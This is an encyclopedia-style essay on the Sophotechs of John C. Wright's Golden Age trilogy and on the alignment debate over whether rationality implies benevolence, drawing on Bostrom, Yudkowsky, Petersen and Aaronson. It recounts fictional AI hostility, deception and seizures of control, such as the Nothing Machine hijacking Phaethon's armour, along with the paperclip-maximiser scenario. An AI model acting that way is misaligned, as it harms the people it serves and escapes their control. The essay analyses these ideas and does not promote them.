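# The Sophotechs of John C. Wright's Golden Age Trilogy

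## The trilogy and its machine minds

The Sophotechs are self-aware machines in *The Golden Age* (2002), *The Phoenix Exultant* (2003) and *The Golden Transcendence* (2003), a science fiction trilogy by the American novelist John C. Wright. They live alongside human beings in the Golden Oecumene, a far-future civilisation that fills the solar system. Each is a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. They are also benevolent, which Wright's characters attribute to the machines' rationality.

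People who discuss AI alignment cite the trilogy mainly for that explanation. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals agree with what human beings intend or value. Much of it concerns final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. If a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself which final goals are worth having, much of the problem would disappear as machines became more intelligent. Many alignment researchers doubt that a machine would do this, and the Sophotechs give them a detailed example of the view they question.

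Early readers compared the Sophotechs to the superintelligences that futurists were then imagining. In *The Golden Age*, a short notice of the first volume, Broderick (2002) described Earthmind, the greatest of the Sophotechs, as "a kind of Sysop". Short for "system operator", the word was used by futurists for a superintelligence that would watch over everything within its reach and prevent harm. Finney (2003), writing on a mailing list for people interested in the far future of technology, called Wright's society a possible variant of "Friendly AI". The phrase came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, who had tried in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to describe the design features that would make an artificial mind benevolent. Finney's comparison fits the outcome better than the method, because Yudkowsky asked what designers would have to build, whereas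 Wright's characters expect a rational mind to become benevolent by thinking.

Wright did not offer the machines as a forecast. In *Interview from 2018*, he named self-aware artificial intelligence and the recording of human minds as the one point where he speculated without any support from science. In *Interview with Liberty Voice*, he recalled fans from the transhumanist movement, which hopes to extend human powers and lifespans through technology, who expected people now living to see the trilogy's inventions. He said they took science fiction more seriously than he did.

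### Wright and the publication of the books

Wright, born in California in 1961, studied law at the College of William and Mary but never practised. He worked as a newspaper reporter and editor and later wrote computer manuals for a defence contractor. *The Golden Age* was his first published novel.

In West's *An Interview with John C. Wright*, Wright says that he was a vehement, proselytising atheist when he wrote *The Golden Age*, and that he converted to Christianity after a heart attack in November 2003. He has since become known as a Catholic writer, as National Catholic Register's *An Interview with Catholic Sci-Fi Author John C. Wright* describes, but these dates count against a religious source for the Sophotechs' goodness. He told *Locus*, in *John C. Wright* (2006), that he believed in an objective morality even as an atheist, and had found it obvious that "ethics is built into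 the structure of the universe". He said this after his conversion, but it agrees with what his characters say.

Tor Books published the first volume in April 2002. Wright had written one long novel, which eventually appeared in three parts. Broderick expected a second half to finish the story in 2003, but by February of that year Finney had seen a claim that the second book had grown too long and the series would become a trilogy. Tor's website then listed *The Phoenix Exultant* for April.

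Sources differ on when the third volume, *The Golden Transcendence*, was published. Locus and SF Encyclopedia's *Wright, John C* date it to 2004, but Kirkus Reviews' *The Golden Transcendence* gives 1 November 2003. The Kirkus date is the better evidence because Kirkus reviews new books for booksellers and librarians at about the time they appear. The Science Fiction Book Club issued all three novels in one volume in 2004.

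Wright says in the 2018 interview that he stole the word "Sophotech", with one letter changed, from the "Sophotects" of Poul Anderson's novel *Harvest of Stars*. Kirkus used Anderson's spelling throughout its review, and Wright himself uses it once in the appendices to the *Golden Age Trilogy*. Most of his other coinages combine Greek and Latin roots, which he chose to give the books a flavour of classical mythology.

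### The Golden Oecumene

Much of the setting grew out of one puzzle. Wright told West that he began with the image of a golden starship, the only one humanity had ever built, and asked what kind of society would build only one. It would have to be rich enough for a private person to pay for the ship and free enough that no government would seize it, but its people would have to be unwilling to use it. Wright's answer was a society of immortals whose immortality depends on machines they cannot take with them. Anyone who sails out of range of those machines risks a real death, and with it the loss of thousands of years of expected life.

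People are immortal because their minds are recorded, and when a person dies, a recorded copy wakes. Sophotech research into what Wright calls noumenal mathematics made it possible to copy a human mind so exactly that neither instruments nor friends and family could tell the copy from the original. The law treats any mind with sufficient continuity of memory as the same person, though philosophers and Sophotechs may hold that the original person is dead.

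The technology that records minds in the Oecumene can also alter them. People add or remove memories, and some have reorganised their brains so thoroughly that an ordinary human cannot follow their thinking. Most also use a sense-filter, a program that deletes whatever they do not wish to notice before it reaches their awareness and fills the gap with a plausible scene. In *The Golden Age*, the hero, Phaethon, switches off his filter in what seems to be a quiet moonlit grove and finds a swarm of shrieking advertisements, two groups of revellers making music at painful volume, and a visitor from Neptune in a body like a walking iceberg. The grove becomes silent again when he switches the filter back on.

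Machines do all the menial work and Sophotechs do all the intellectual work. Humans are left with enterprise, which means thinking of something others might enjoy and directing rented machines to make it. The resulting wealth is so great that an average labourer commands more energy and resources than the military budgets of earlier ages could buy.

Government has almost disappeared because people have so little to quarrel over. Humans have a Parliament, independent machines have a Meeting of the Minds, and a court called the Curia settles legal disputes, but people seldom call on any of them because simulations usually predict the result. Parliament cannot help anyone in difficulty. It debates the boundaries of intellectual property and the taxes that pay the salary of Atkins, a soldier. The Sophotechs hold no office and declined even the vote. Their advice is enormously influential, but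 Finney, who reconstructed the history from the first volume alone, went further than Wright's appendices support in writing that they had "imposed their benevolent rule on humans".

The strongest social power belongs to a private body, the College of Hortators (the name means "those who urge"). Wright presents it as an answer to a paradox. A free government must leave culture in private hands, yet the society stays free only if its people keep and pass on the values that support freedom. Because the state may not compel them to do this, the College urges them, and organises a boycott when urging fails. Many ordinary contracts in the Oecumene contain clauses, often in the fine print, that oblige the parties to join the College's embargoes. A person whom the College condemns can lose access to nearly everything without anyone using force against him. Wright told West that the idea followed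 from libertarian theory, which objects to force but not to boycotts or to monopolies that arise in a free market.

Finney called the result a libertarian utopia. Wright rejected the label in 2018, saying that the trilogy is the opposite of utopian fiction because poverty, war and death persist in it despite unimaginable wealth and excellent laws. He had been less firm earlier, when he told West that the logic of the story required "an Ayn Rand utopia" and then added that utopias are unrealistic.

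### The named Sophotechs

"Sophotech" covers minds of very different sizes. Wright's first appendix, a list of characters, gives many of them a capacity in "cycles":

| Mind | Role | Capacity in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Harrier | Consulting detective | 100,000 |
| Monomachos | Barrister | 100,000 |
| Rhadamanthus | Manor-house of the Silver-Grey school | 1 million |
| Eveningstar | Manor-house of the Red school | 1 million |
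| Nebuchednezzar | Adviser to the College of Hortators | 10 million |
| The Ennead | Nine groups of Sophotechs | Over 1 billion for each group |
| Aurelian | Host of the millennial celebration | 50 billion |
| Earthmind | Unified mind of the machines on and near Earth | 1 trillion |

The appendix does not define a cycle, so the figures are more useful for ranking the machines than for measuring them. Earthmind has a million times the capacity of Rhadamanthus and ten million times that of Harrier. Even the smaller machines far surpass human beings. In the opening chapter, Wright writes that the machines maintaining the sense-filter's illusions run at a million or a billion times the speed of human thought.

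Rhadamanthus is the Sophotech that Phaethon knows best. A manor-house in the Oecumene is a mind as well as a residence, and its members depend on it for advice and for much of what they see and remember. Rhadamanthus belongs to the Silver-Grey school, which Phaethon's father, Helion, founded and which keeps up old customs such as speaking aloud. Eveningstar does the same work for the Red school, whose members have very different tastes and are holding one of the noisy parties outside Phaethon's grove. The Sophotech Nebuchednezzar advises the Hortators, who will condemn Phaethon.

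Earthmind is the single consciousness that the computers on Earth and in near orbit form when they join from time to time. It has no separate machine of its own. Broderick took it to consist of the nine greatest Sophotechs, but Wright lists those nine, the Ennead, separately.

Minds this powerful are awkward for a novelist because, as Wright pointed out to West, they could see through any deception in the story, and a mystery needs deceptions. He solved this by making the Sophotechs preoccupied, or willing to let a masquerade go on. The trilogy therefore opens during a months-long costume festival, where guests may conceal their identities, while the whole civilisation prepares for the Transcendence. In this event, held once in a thousand years, people enter states of mind far above the human.

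### Phaethon's story

On the hundred-and-first night of the festival, Phaethon leaves a dull party and meets an old man in a grove of artificial trees. The old man refuses to believe that he is Phaethon, saying the real Phaethon would be ashamed to appear there. Puzzled, Phaethon inspects his sense-filter and finds three commands that he cannot remember giving. They hide an artistic performance at Destiny Lake, all sight or mention of visitors from Neptune, and any news of a recent disaster near Mercury. He evidently gave these commands himself and then made himself forget them.

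Phaethon then discovers that centuries of his memories are missing and that he agreed to their erasure. According to TV Tropes' *The Golden Oecumene*, the memories concern something some people regard as a shameful crime and others as true heroism, and Phaethon learns that he will be shunned and exiled if he recovers them. He recovers them anyway, and the College of Hortators exiles him. The forgotten project was the *Phoenix Exultant*, the golden starship from Wright's original image, in which Phaethon had meant to carry human life to other stars.

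*The Phoenix Exultant* shows what exile means in a society that runs on shared machinery. No one may trade with Phaethon or give him food, drink, shelter or charity, and anyone who does risks exile too. The machine network is closed to him, so he cannot read street signs or hear the public music, and other people's sense-filters delete him from view. He travels to Talaimannar, on Ceylon, where other outcasts live. Wright lists them under "Mortals" in his cast of characters. Daphne, a copy of Phaethon's wife, finds him there, and with help from her and Atkins he learns that an enemy tricked him into exile.

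The enemy comes from the Silent Oecumene, a lost human colony at the black hole Cygnus X-1, a thousand light years away. Its founders left the solar system before anyone had built a Sophotech, on a voyage that lasted generations. The colony flourished, then sent a cryptic message and went silent. In the third volume its agent, a Neptunian named Xenophon, legally owns the *Phoenix Exultant*, and Phaethon has to let him aboard. Xenophon tells him that the Sophotechs are evil and mean to control the universe into the remotest future, while the Silent Oecumene stands for human freedom. The reviewer for Kirkus found these arguments plausible, and Phaethon cannot dismiss them because life with the Sophotechs has been pleasant, since patient conspirators would have made it pleasant too. Behind Xenophon is the Nothing Machine, a superintelligence hostile to the Golden Oecumene and its Sophotechs,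 which Phaethon eventually has to confront. Its existence is a problem for anyone who believes that great intelligence makes a mind good.

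## Why the Sophotechs are good, according to the novels

Wright's characters explain the goodness of the Sophotechs in pieces, often in the middle of a quarrel about something else, so a reader has to assemble the argument from several scenes. It has four premises:

1. Moral truths are objective, and reason can find them. Rhadamanthus implies this when he separates what is wrong from what is illegal.
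2. A mind able to inspect and rewrite itself removes its own errors and contradictions. Phaethon believes that Sophotechs are free of contradiction, but he only implies that they became so by correcting themselves.
3. Aggression rests on such an error. The Nothing Machine states this openly as Phaethon's view, and Eveningstar argues along similar lines.
4. A perfectly rational mind acts on the moral truths it finds. Helion implies this when he complains that Sophotechs put integrity before pity.

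If all four are true, an intelligent enough machine will give up aggression even if nobody designed it to be peaceful. That conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.

The most compact version of the argument comes from an enemy, the Nothing Machine, which lists Phaethon's beliefs in *La trascendencia dorada* (Wright, 2004), the Spanish translation of the third volume. Phaethon thinks that a Sophotech's thoughts must match reality, and that because reality is consistent, the Sophotech must be consistent too. He calls this integrity. He thinks that starting violence is a kind of hypocrisy, since nobody who conquers or kills wants to be conquered or killed, and he calls avoiding it morality. The Nothing Machine also infers that he must think the Sophotechs benevolent, because he follows them into mortal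 danger. Phaethon answers only that he sees no contradiction in this summary.

### The premises in the text

Phaethon attempts only one violent act in the first volume. He tries to smash the crystal casket where Eveningstar keeps the sleeping body of his original wife, Daphne Prime, who has shut herself in a permanent dream. He fails and insists that he did nothing wrong. Rhadamanthus agrees that he broke no law but adds that "not everything which is wrong is illegal". This implies a standard above the law, though that standard could come from custom as easily as from reason.

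Phaethon makes a stronger claim to the Eleemosynary Composition, a mass-mind that joins many people into one. He says that every part of reality is logically connected to every other part, so a liar who rejects one part must end up rejecting all of it. When the Composition objects that logic does not come first in human affairs, he replies that it comes first in everything. He does not show that this reality includes moral truths. Moral realists believe that it does, and that these truths hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. Wright told *Locus* that he held this view himself.

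Phaethon's father, Helion, disagrees with part of this. He accepts that Sophotechs can advise Parliament, because he regards laws as a matter of logic and common sense. But he says they cannot choose people's desires for them or guide their culture and values, which he calls "a question of the spirit". If Helion is right, reason can determine what justice requires but leaves open much of what makes a life good.

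The Oecumene's human beings can also rewrite their minds and often make them worse, which counts against the idea that a mind will correct itself. Helion once exchanged personalities with his closest friend, Hyacinth, for a year and a day. Afterwards both men claimed to be Helion, and the College of Hortators ruled that Hyacinth was the copy. Hyacinth then gave himself false memories of having won and set his sense-filter to hide any evidence against them. To pay for the illusion he sold his body, his seven spare lives and finally his memory and intelligence, until too little of him remained to be conscious. Phaethon makes a smaller mistake of the same kind shortly before he visits the casket. Afraid of acting rashly, he uses a public machine to raise his pride to the highest recommended level, and the pride helps drive him to violence.

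Both men could inspect and edit themselves, and both did so to escape a feeling or a fact. A self-editing mind therefore becomes more accurate only if it already wants accuracy more than comfort, as Phaethon assumes Sophotechs do. One could defend him by pointing out that any agent needs true beliefs to get what it wants, so even a selfish machine would correct its mistakes about the world, but this would give it no reason to correct its aims.

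Eveningstar argues against aggression after she stops Phaethon's arm. She reminds him that many people would like to do worse to him than burglary, and asks, "Why should they restrain themselves when it seems that you do not?" On her account, he is wrong to exempt himself from a rule that he needs everyone else to keep.

This is a good reason for Phaethon to behave, but it does not show that aggression is irrational in general. A murderer who wants to kill and also wants to stay alive contradicts himself only if he accepts that other people may do to him whatever he may do to them. Phaethon has a practical motive to accept that principle because his enemies can hurt him, but a machine that nobody could hurt would need a different motive. Wright gives a third version in his appendices, writing that violence is avoidable if all parties rank cooperation above conflict. A single party with other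 priorities can therefore bring the violence back.

The Sophotechs also behave more strictly than this premise requires. In the third volume, Wright explains that they design weapons for the soldier Atkins but refuse to use them, and will not kill even in self-defence. An objection to starting violence would still allow self-defence, but the machines give a separate reason for refusing, which is that only living beings may end a life.

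The last premise concerns motivation. Many philosophers hold some form of motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. The Sophotechs would be an extreme case, since the Nothing Machine describes them as having no gap between will and action. Phaethon shows the human gap when he raises his fist over the casket, knowing that he is being foolish, and brings it down anyway.

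Wright's explanation seems to be that human passions keep people from acting on their judgement. Helion warns his son that access to Rhadamanthus will give him godlike powers while leaving him with "the passions and distempers of a merely human spirit". A mind without those passions would have fewer obstacles to acting on its judgement, but it would still need a motive to do so. A machine might conclude that cruelty is wrong and have no interest in acting on that conclusion.

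Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that the Sophotechs are peaceful, not that they are kind. It doesn't explain Eveningstar's small kindnesses, which a machine that merely avoided aggression would have no reason to show. When Phaethon arrives without Rhadamanthus to translate for him, she rearranges her surroundings to suit his senses, at her own expense and, she tells him, out of charity and good-fellowship. After his attempt on the casket, she asks for a gesture of contrition instead of calling the constables. Rhadamanthus lets Phaethon see that Eveningstar is trying to keep him out of trouble with the Hortators.

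### Reasoning or inheritance

The appendices contain another explanation, which relies much less on the discovery of moral truth. Wright says there that the Sophotechs have, since early in their history, chosen mental architectures for themselves that minimise irreconcilable differences of opinion. When they disagree, they alter their own deep structures and adopt compromises about which aims come first. He describes this as a kind of self-programming that left them ready to make "any self-sacrifice necessary to maintain the social order". Simpler artificial minds followed their example.

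Wright also traces Earthmind's morals to a period before any Sophotech existed. In the Fifth Era, new kinds of brain produced populations that could not understand one another, and the mass-minds that tried to govern them fell into deception and war. People then revived an old philosophy with an absolute moral standard, under which nobody would start a fight, whatever the provocation. Many of the Oecumene's scholars say that the deep structures behind what Wright calls Earthmind's "rather callous and laissez-faire moral priorities" formed in this period. Some administrative and police programs of that age, none of them superintelligent, later became part of Earthmind's core operating system.

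Scaramouche, an agent of the enemy, draws a hostile conclusion from a similar history. He tells Phaethon that builders have used the same template for every self-aware machine since the Sixth Era, so they all share the same unchallenged moral postulates. Wright makes him an unreliable witness, who invents a story in which Phaethon's forgotten crime was to build a Sophotech "beyond good and evil" and then tries to murder Phaethon. His point about the template still deserves attention because the appendices confirm that some of Earthmind's priorities are older than Earthmind.

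The two explanations are compatible if the Sophotechs examined the code they inherited and found it sound. The code's origin gives this some support. People adopted it because it let minds that could not understand one another live together, and the arrival of superintelligent machines created the same difficulty on a larger scale. A Sophotech might have worked out the code for itself if nobody had supplied it.

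In the appendices, the Sophotechs' goodness still depends more on what they inherited than the characters admit. A machine that redesigns itself to avoid conflict must already prefer peace, or it would have no reason to choose that design over one better suited to winning. Machines that began by wanting conquest could have revised themselves to become better conquerors. Agreement among Sophotechs is also weak evidence of a moral truth, because they started from related designs and then deliberately removed many of their remaining differences. Better evidence would come from a superintelligence with different makers and a different starting point.

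### The Nothing Machine

The Nothing Machine gives its own history in the third volume. In the Seventh Era, the people of the Silent Oecumene brought their founder, Ao Ormgorgon, back to life. He forbade the construction of Sophotechs and instead ordered machines that would match them in speed and wisdom but surpass them in goodness and care for human needs. The Spanish text calls these machines "filantropotecs". The Nothing Machine says that it is one of them, "a machine of love", and that they serve life, whereas the Sophotechs serve logic.

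Earthmind has a different diagnosis. She thinks the machine's makers introduced errors into its thinking, and that it does not know they are there. Phaethon, who carries out the plan she bases on this diagnosis, therefore regards the machine as irrational and immune to logic. He carries a virus that Daphne calls the gadfly, and plans to introduce it when the machine enters his ship's mind. The review *Philosophical SF armed with ray guns* recounts that Phaethon and Daphne take the ship, the *Phoenix Exultant*, down into the sun to find the machine. It lives inside a tiny black hole and appears to them as a masked lord of the Silent Oecumene in a robe that gives off music.

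The machine has already seen through the plan. Phaethon expected it to seize the ship, but it says it wants him more than the ship. The virus can work only if the machine enters the ship's mind voluntarily, so Phaethon has to persuade it, yet he believes that nobody can. The machine points out that he would not need a virus if it could follow an argument, and that arguing is useless if it cannot.

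In an earlier scene of the same volume, the enemy offers an answer to this dilemma. The machine's agent, which has taken over the body of the Neptunian Xenophon, tells Phaethon that the Golden Oecumene has tampered with his mind. Phaethon asks what use arguing is if his judgement is corrupt. The agent replies that argument might show the part of him that is still sound how corrupt the rest has become. The same could be true of the Nothing Machine. A partly damaged reasoner may be able to notice a contradiction and consent to a repair, even if it could not have found the fault alone.

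The scene also shows why a mind might refuse. Phaethon connects his brain to a device that can check it for tampering, but the agent has secretly taken over the device and uses it to seize control of Phaethon's armour. In the few microseconds of fighting that follow, the agent destroys the copy of Atkins hiding on the bridge. The Nothing Machine has similar reason to be wary of a virus from Earthmind.

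Its main argument is that Phaethon's beliefs about integrity, morality and benevolence cannot all be true. It reasons as follows:

1. A being with perfect integrity accepts no necessary evils and takes responsibility for everything that it knows will follow from its acts.
2. The Sophotechs invented the technology for recording and editing minds, and foresaw that people would misuse it. Hyacinth's death and Daphne Prime's endless dream were among the results.
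3. They could not suppress the invention without dishonesty, and could not prevent its misuse without force.
4. They released it anyway, and so treated the harm to human beings with indifference.
5. Indifference of that kind is incompatible with benevolence, so the Sophotechs cannot want humanity to prosper.

The machine then extends the case to all of humanity, saying that the Sophotechs would have to assist if someone persuaded everyone to commit suicide, provided nobody used force. It also says that trillions of years from now, when the stars have burned out, a single Cosmic Mind will remain. That mind will share out the last energy peacefully and erase itself memory by memory, because it would rather die than fight. The machine argues that living things must put survival first, even if that means war, and that the war over those last resources has already begun. Daphne answers that this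 is a half-truth. Rhadamanthus and Eveningstar have told her that people would join the Cosmic Mind voluntarily, and they never spoke of eliminating anyone.

The fifth step of the argument does not follow from the fourth. Someone can foresee that a freedom will do harm, permit it because the alternative is worse or because he has no right to forbid it, and still want people to do well, as parents of adult children often do. The first step is also doubtful, because the appendices describe the Sophotechs as willing to compromise and to sacrifice themselves, whereas the Nothing Machine says that perfect integrity excludes both. But the Nothing Machine has found the real gap in the case for the Sophotechs, which is that they could decline to attack people without caring what happens to them.

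It is harder to say whether the Nothing Machine's own position is contradictory. It calls itself benevolent and defends a war in which living beings would destroy one another. That is a contradiction if it values each life, but not if it values only the survival of life somewhere. Calling the second aim monstrous is a moral objection and doesn't show a mistake in reasoning. Phaethon and Earthmind need there to be such a mistake, because otherwise the Nothing Machine is a superintelligence with bad goals and a counterexample to what Phaethon believes about machines.

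Earthmind diagnoses a specific fault in the hostile machine, an error in its thinking that its makers put there and that it is unaware of. One could look for this error separately from the hostility, so the thesis can be tested, at least in principle. No event in the story could count against the thesis if hostility were itself the proof of damage. If the machine learned of the error and changed its mind, that would favour the thesis. If it examined all of its own thinking, found no error and remained hostile, Phaethon would be wrong.

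The test would be fair only if the gadfly virus exposed the machine's errors without changing its goals. If the virus made the machine friendly, the result would show no more about reason than Phaethon's artificially raised pride shows about courage. The machine must accept the virus voluntarily, which offers some protection, but a mind can consent to a change it does not understand. Wright also decides how the test comes out, so the Nothing Machine can illustrate what his thesis predicts but cannot provide evidence that the prediction is true.

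A smaller case in the first volume is hard to reconcile with the thesis. Scaramouche attacks Phaethon with a self-aware virus somewhat more intelligent than a human being. The virus knows that it will live for only a microsecond and wonders about the world outside. Within a few nanoseconds it multiplies into a civilisation with its own art and literature. Its reflections do not make it hesitate to stop Phaethon's heart and erase every copy of him, as it was ordered to do. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the virus had too little intelligence, or too little freedom to change its orders. If so, being able to reason about one's existence is not enough to make a mind good, and they need to explain what else is required.

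The Golden Oecumene survives the crisis, and Phaethon goes on to establish colonies. But Wright describes the age that follows as warlike, with attacks from the Silent Oecumene "both physical and subtle". The encounter in the sun therefore does not persuade the whole of the rival civilisation. Wright adds that even Earthmind cannot foresee every outcome.

### What Wright has said since about machine minds

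Wright's later view of real machines is closer to his appendices than to Phaethon's speeches. He told Liberty Voice in 2014 that he had argued with transhumanist readers of the trilogy. He had told them that the main problem with their hopes was moral, though he also thought the technical problems insurmountable, since nobody has a precise scientific definition of thought or a way to measure it. One reader answered that people should not teach a superior intelligence any human moral standard, but should let it arrive by trial and error at whatever moral philosophy it saw fit.

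Wright called this claim astonishing. He thought it assumed that humans are so wicked that teaching a machine even the Golden Rule would corrupt the machine. He warned that a man who prizes genius over saintliness will easily be tempted to make an idol of an artificial intellect, "complete with human sacrifice". He conceded that perhaps only the man who made the claim believed it.

Phaethon's confidence in the Sophotechs is compatible with teaching them morality, though it might seem to favour the transhumanist, because a mind that can find moral truth by reasoning should not need lessons. Someone who thinks arithmetic is objective still teaches it to children, and Wright could hold that moral truths are open to reason and that a new mind should start with the ones people already know. But if a machine needs that start to become good, intelligence alone does not explain why the Sophotechs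 are good.

In the 2018 interview, Wright said that he knew of no science behind self-aware machines. He also said that if he rewrote the trilogy as fantasy, only the props and setting would change, and the Sophotechs would become "tame genii or else benevolent angelic powers". He did not choose between them, although a tame genie is safe because someone has mastered it, while an angel is safe because it is good.

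## Does rationality imply benevolence?

The main philosophical challenge to the Sophotechs is the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so the same skill could be used to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed a few weak exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a clever mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

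Wright's characters argue from rationality, which may be more than skill at planning. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake, but Parfit thought his preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, but says such a man could still plan superbly. Similarly, he says that even if every fully rational mind would understand the moral facts and act on them, a mind might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty this requires.

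Bostrom and Phaethon could therefore both be right. The Sophotechs might be good because they are rational in the full sense, while a machine that was only very good at planning would not be. The disagreement is over whether full rationality comes with intelligence or has to come from somewhere else.

Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that some possible minds may never be likely to be built. To show a practical danger, he also has to argue that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. The economist Bryan Caplan, answering Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016), agreed that machines are not "automatically nice" but did not accept that this makes them likely to be dangerous.

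Phaethon thinks that a hostile superintelligence must be damaged, so the weaker claim, that one could be hostile and undamaged, would be enough to prove him wrong. Someone who thought only that most superintelligences will turn out well could accept that claim, but would need evidence about how people build them.

### Moral truth and the motive to follow it

A critic can deny moral realism. If there are no moral truths for reason to find, two flawless reasoners who start with different aims may never agree. They might still keep the peace, but only as a bargain. In 1739 David Hume observed that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) raised this gap in response to the suggestion that a superintelligence could work out its own goals. A machine could know every fact about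 the world, including what people want, and still have no reason to treat those facts as instructions.

A moral realist can reply that reasoning can discover moral facts as it discovers other facts. Humans evolved to survive but discovered calculus, so general reasoning seems to reach subjects it didn't evolve for, and a far better reasoner should be able to see that agony is bad. But mathematicians usually find their errors by running into contradictions, and a consistent set of cruel values may never produce one. If a mind improves its values only by removing inconsistencies, its final values may depend on its initial ones.

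Hume also held that belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so on his account a machine could discover that cruelty is wrong and carry on as before. Motivational internalists disagree, because they hold that judging something wrong brings with it some motive to avoid it. But that motive may be weak, and a machine might be drawn slightly towards mercy and much more strongly towards making paperclips.

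For this reason Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He points out that a strong enough standing desire could override any motive that moral beliefs produce, and that a very intelligent agent might never acquire such beliefs. Wright's argument therefore requires an unusually strong internalism, in which moral judgement overrides every competing aim.

A machine that found the moral truth and obeyed it might still be bad for human beings. An essay on the blog of Oxford University Press (2015) imagines superintelligences whose desires change when they discover God or a cosmic purpose. It cautions against assuming that minds which converge on correct values will be friendly to us. If the true morality told agents to produce as much happiness as possible, for instance, a perfectly moral machine might replace humanity with minds that were easier to please. Wright avoids this problem because Phaethon's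 morality is mainly a rule against starting violence, which protects people however little their happiness adds to the total.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky once held a view close to Phaethon's. In his essay *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls learning of the idea of smarter-than-human intelligence in 1996 and deciding at once to spend his life creating it. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He had used his own intelligence to build his code of ethics, so he assumed that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

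By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If life has a meaning, humans have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to do so. Building one is therefore right if anything is. By this argument, anyone who warned that the machine might wipe out humanity had to be saying either that wiping out humanity would be right or that nothing was right.

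Bostrom questioned the assumption behind this in an email exchange preserved in a post by Yudkowsky (1998). He thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to recognise good and bad, but that whether it acted accordingly would depend on how moral it was, so he recommended building in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted a machine that looked for correct answers, because designers who fixed its values in advance might fix the wrong ones. He warned that a machine told to preserve human life under too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever in misery and forbid them to change. He also said that it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

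Yudkowsky began to lose confidence in 2000 over what seemed a small point. As he explains in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people would prefer a machine not to kill them even if life were meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's research institute. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins an answer, so he tried to design a fallback morality for that case, and for the first time had to think about how to put a morality into a machine.

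Yudkowsky eventually concluded that he had thought of "should" as a kind of essence that would move any mind that derived it. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel every possible mind would also be what people mean by "right". Phaethon's case depends on the same assumption. But there might be no argument that moves every mind, and if there were, its conclusion might be one that humans would call monstrous. Yudkowsky's change of mind doesn't prove that superintelligences will be amoral, and his old worry about locking in the wrong values is still a good one. The most detailed argument on Wright's side starts from a similar worry.

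### Arguments that intelligent minds will become good

Immanuel Kant offers Wright the most direct support, because he thought that immorality is a failure of reason. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes a tradition running from Kant to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in which an agent becomes ethical simply by seeking a consistent policy for action. If Kant and Korsgaard are right, starting violence is a contradiction, as Phaethon believes, and a fully rational mind would avoid it. Such a mind might also reject the values its designers gave it, which would be alarming if those values were good but welcome if they were bad.

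Petersen finds this too controversial to rely on, and cites an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and is completely consistent about it. Phaethon's charge of hypocrisy fails against this Caligula because he can accept that other people may torture him too. A Kantian can insist that Caligula is still irrational, but then has to explain why a machine that plans well must have the kind of rationality that Caligula lacks.

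Petersen's own argument begins with the difficulty of telling a machine to maximise paperclips. Designers would have to specify whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if nobody will ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. They could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. This is puzzling because learning requires a standard of success, and that standard would seem to be the machine's real final goal. Petersen makes coherence the standard. The machine adjusts its aims and beliefs until they fit together, and it can revise any of them.

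He then turns to personal identity. A machine with a long-term plan needs its later selves to continue the plan. Because software can be copied and split, the machine will find no sharp distinction between a later self and a separate descendant that shares its goals. Petersen argues that the machine has a similar connection to its designers. They gave it its initial direction, so it should consult their purposes when working out its own, and it would conclude that they wanted clips people could use. Even if the designer were a mad scientist bent on revenge, the machine would not sharply distinguish her goals from those of other people. It would therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to what ethical reasoning is.

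Petersen's argument supports the premise that a self-correcting mind will correct its aims as well as its beliefs, and it does so without assuming moral realism. It is weakest where it moves from successors to predecessors. A planner wants its successors to share its goals because that helps to achieve them, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Many people know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that spread their genes, and use contraception anyway. Petersen also concedes that his argument fails for a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify completely. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

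In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the orthogonality thesis as a possibility but objects to it as a prediction. He argues that anyone who believes its practical version can no longer see education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. He finds it odd that the paperclip maximiser of the usual story masters moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses it to question its own orders. He answers the objection that some Nazis had doctorates by saying that most of these men were second-rate, though he admits exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

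Aaronson's evidence comes from human beings, who usually have some sympathy for others before their education begins. Learning may be able to extend that sympathy but not create it. His point applies better to machines trained on human writing, which get both their knowledge and many of their values from it, but their goodness would then come partly from the people who wrote it. Aaronson has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he conceded that they had seen further ahead than he had, though he was still preparing to debate orthogonality with Soares that weekend.

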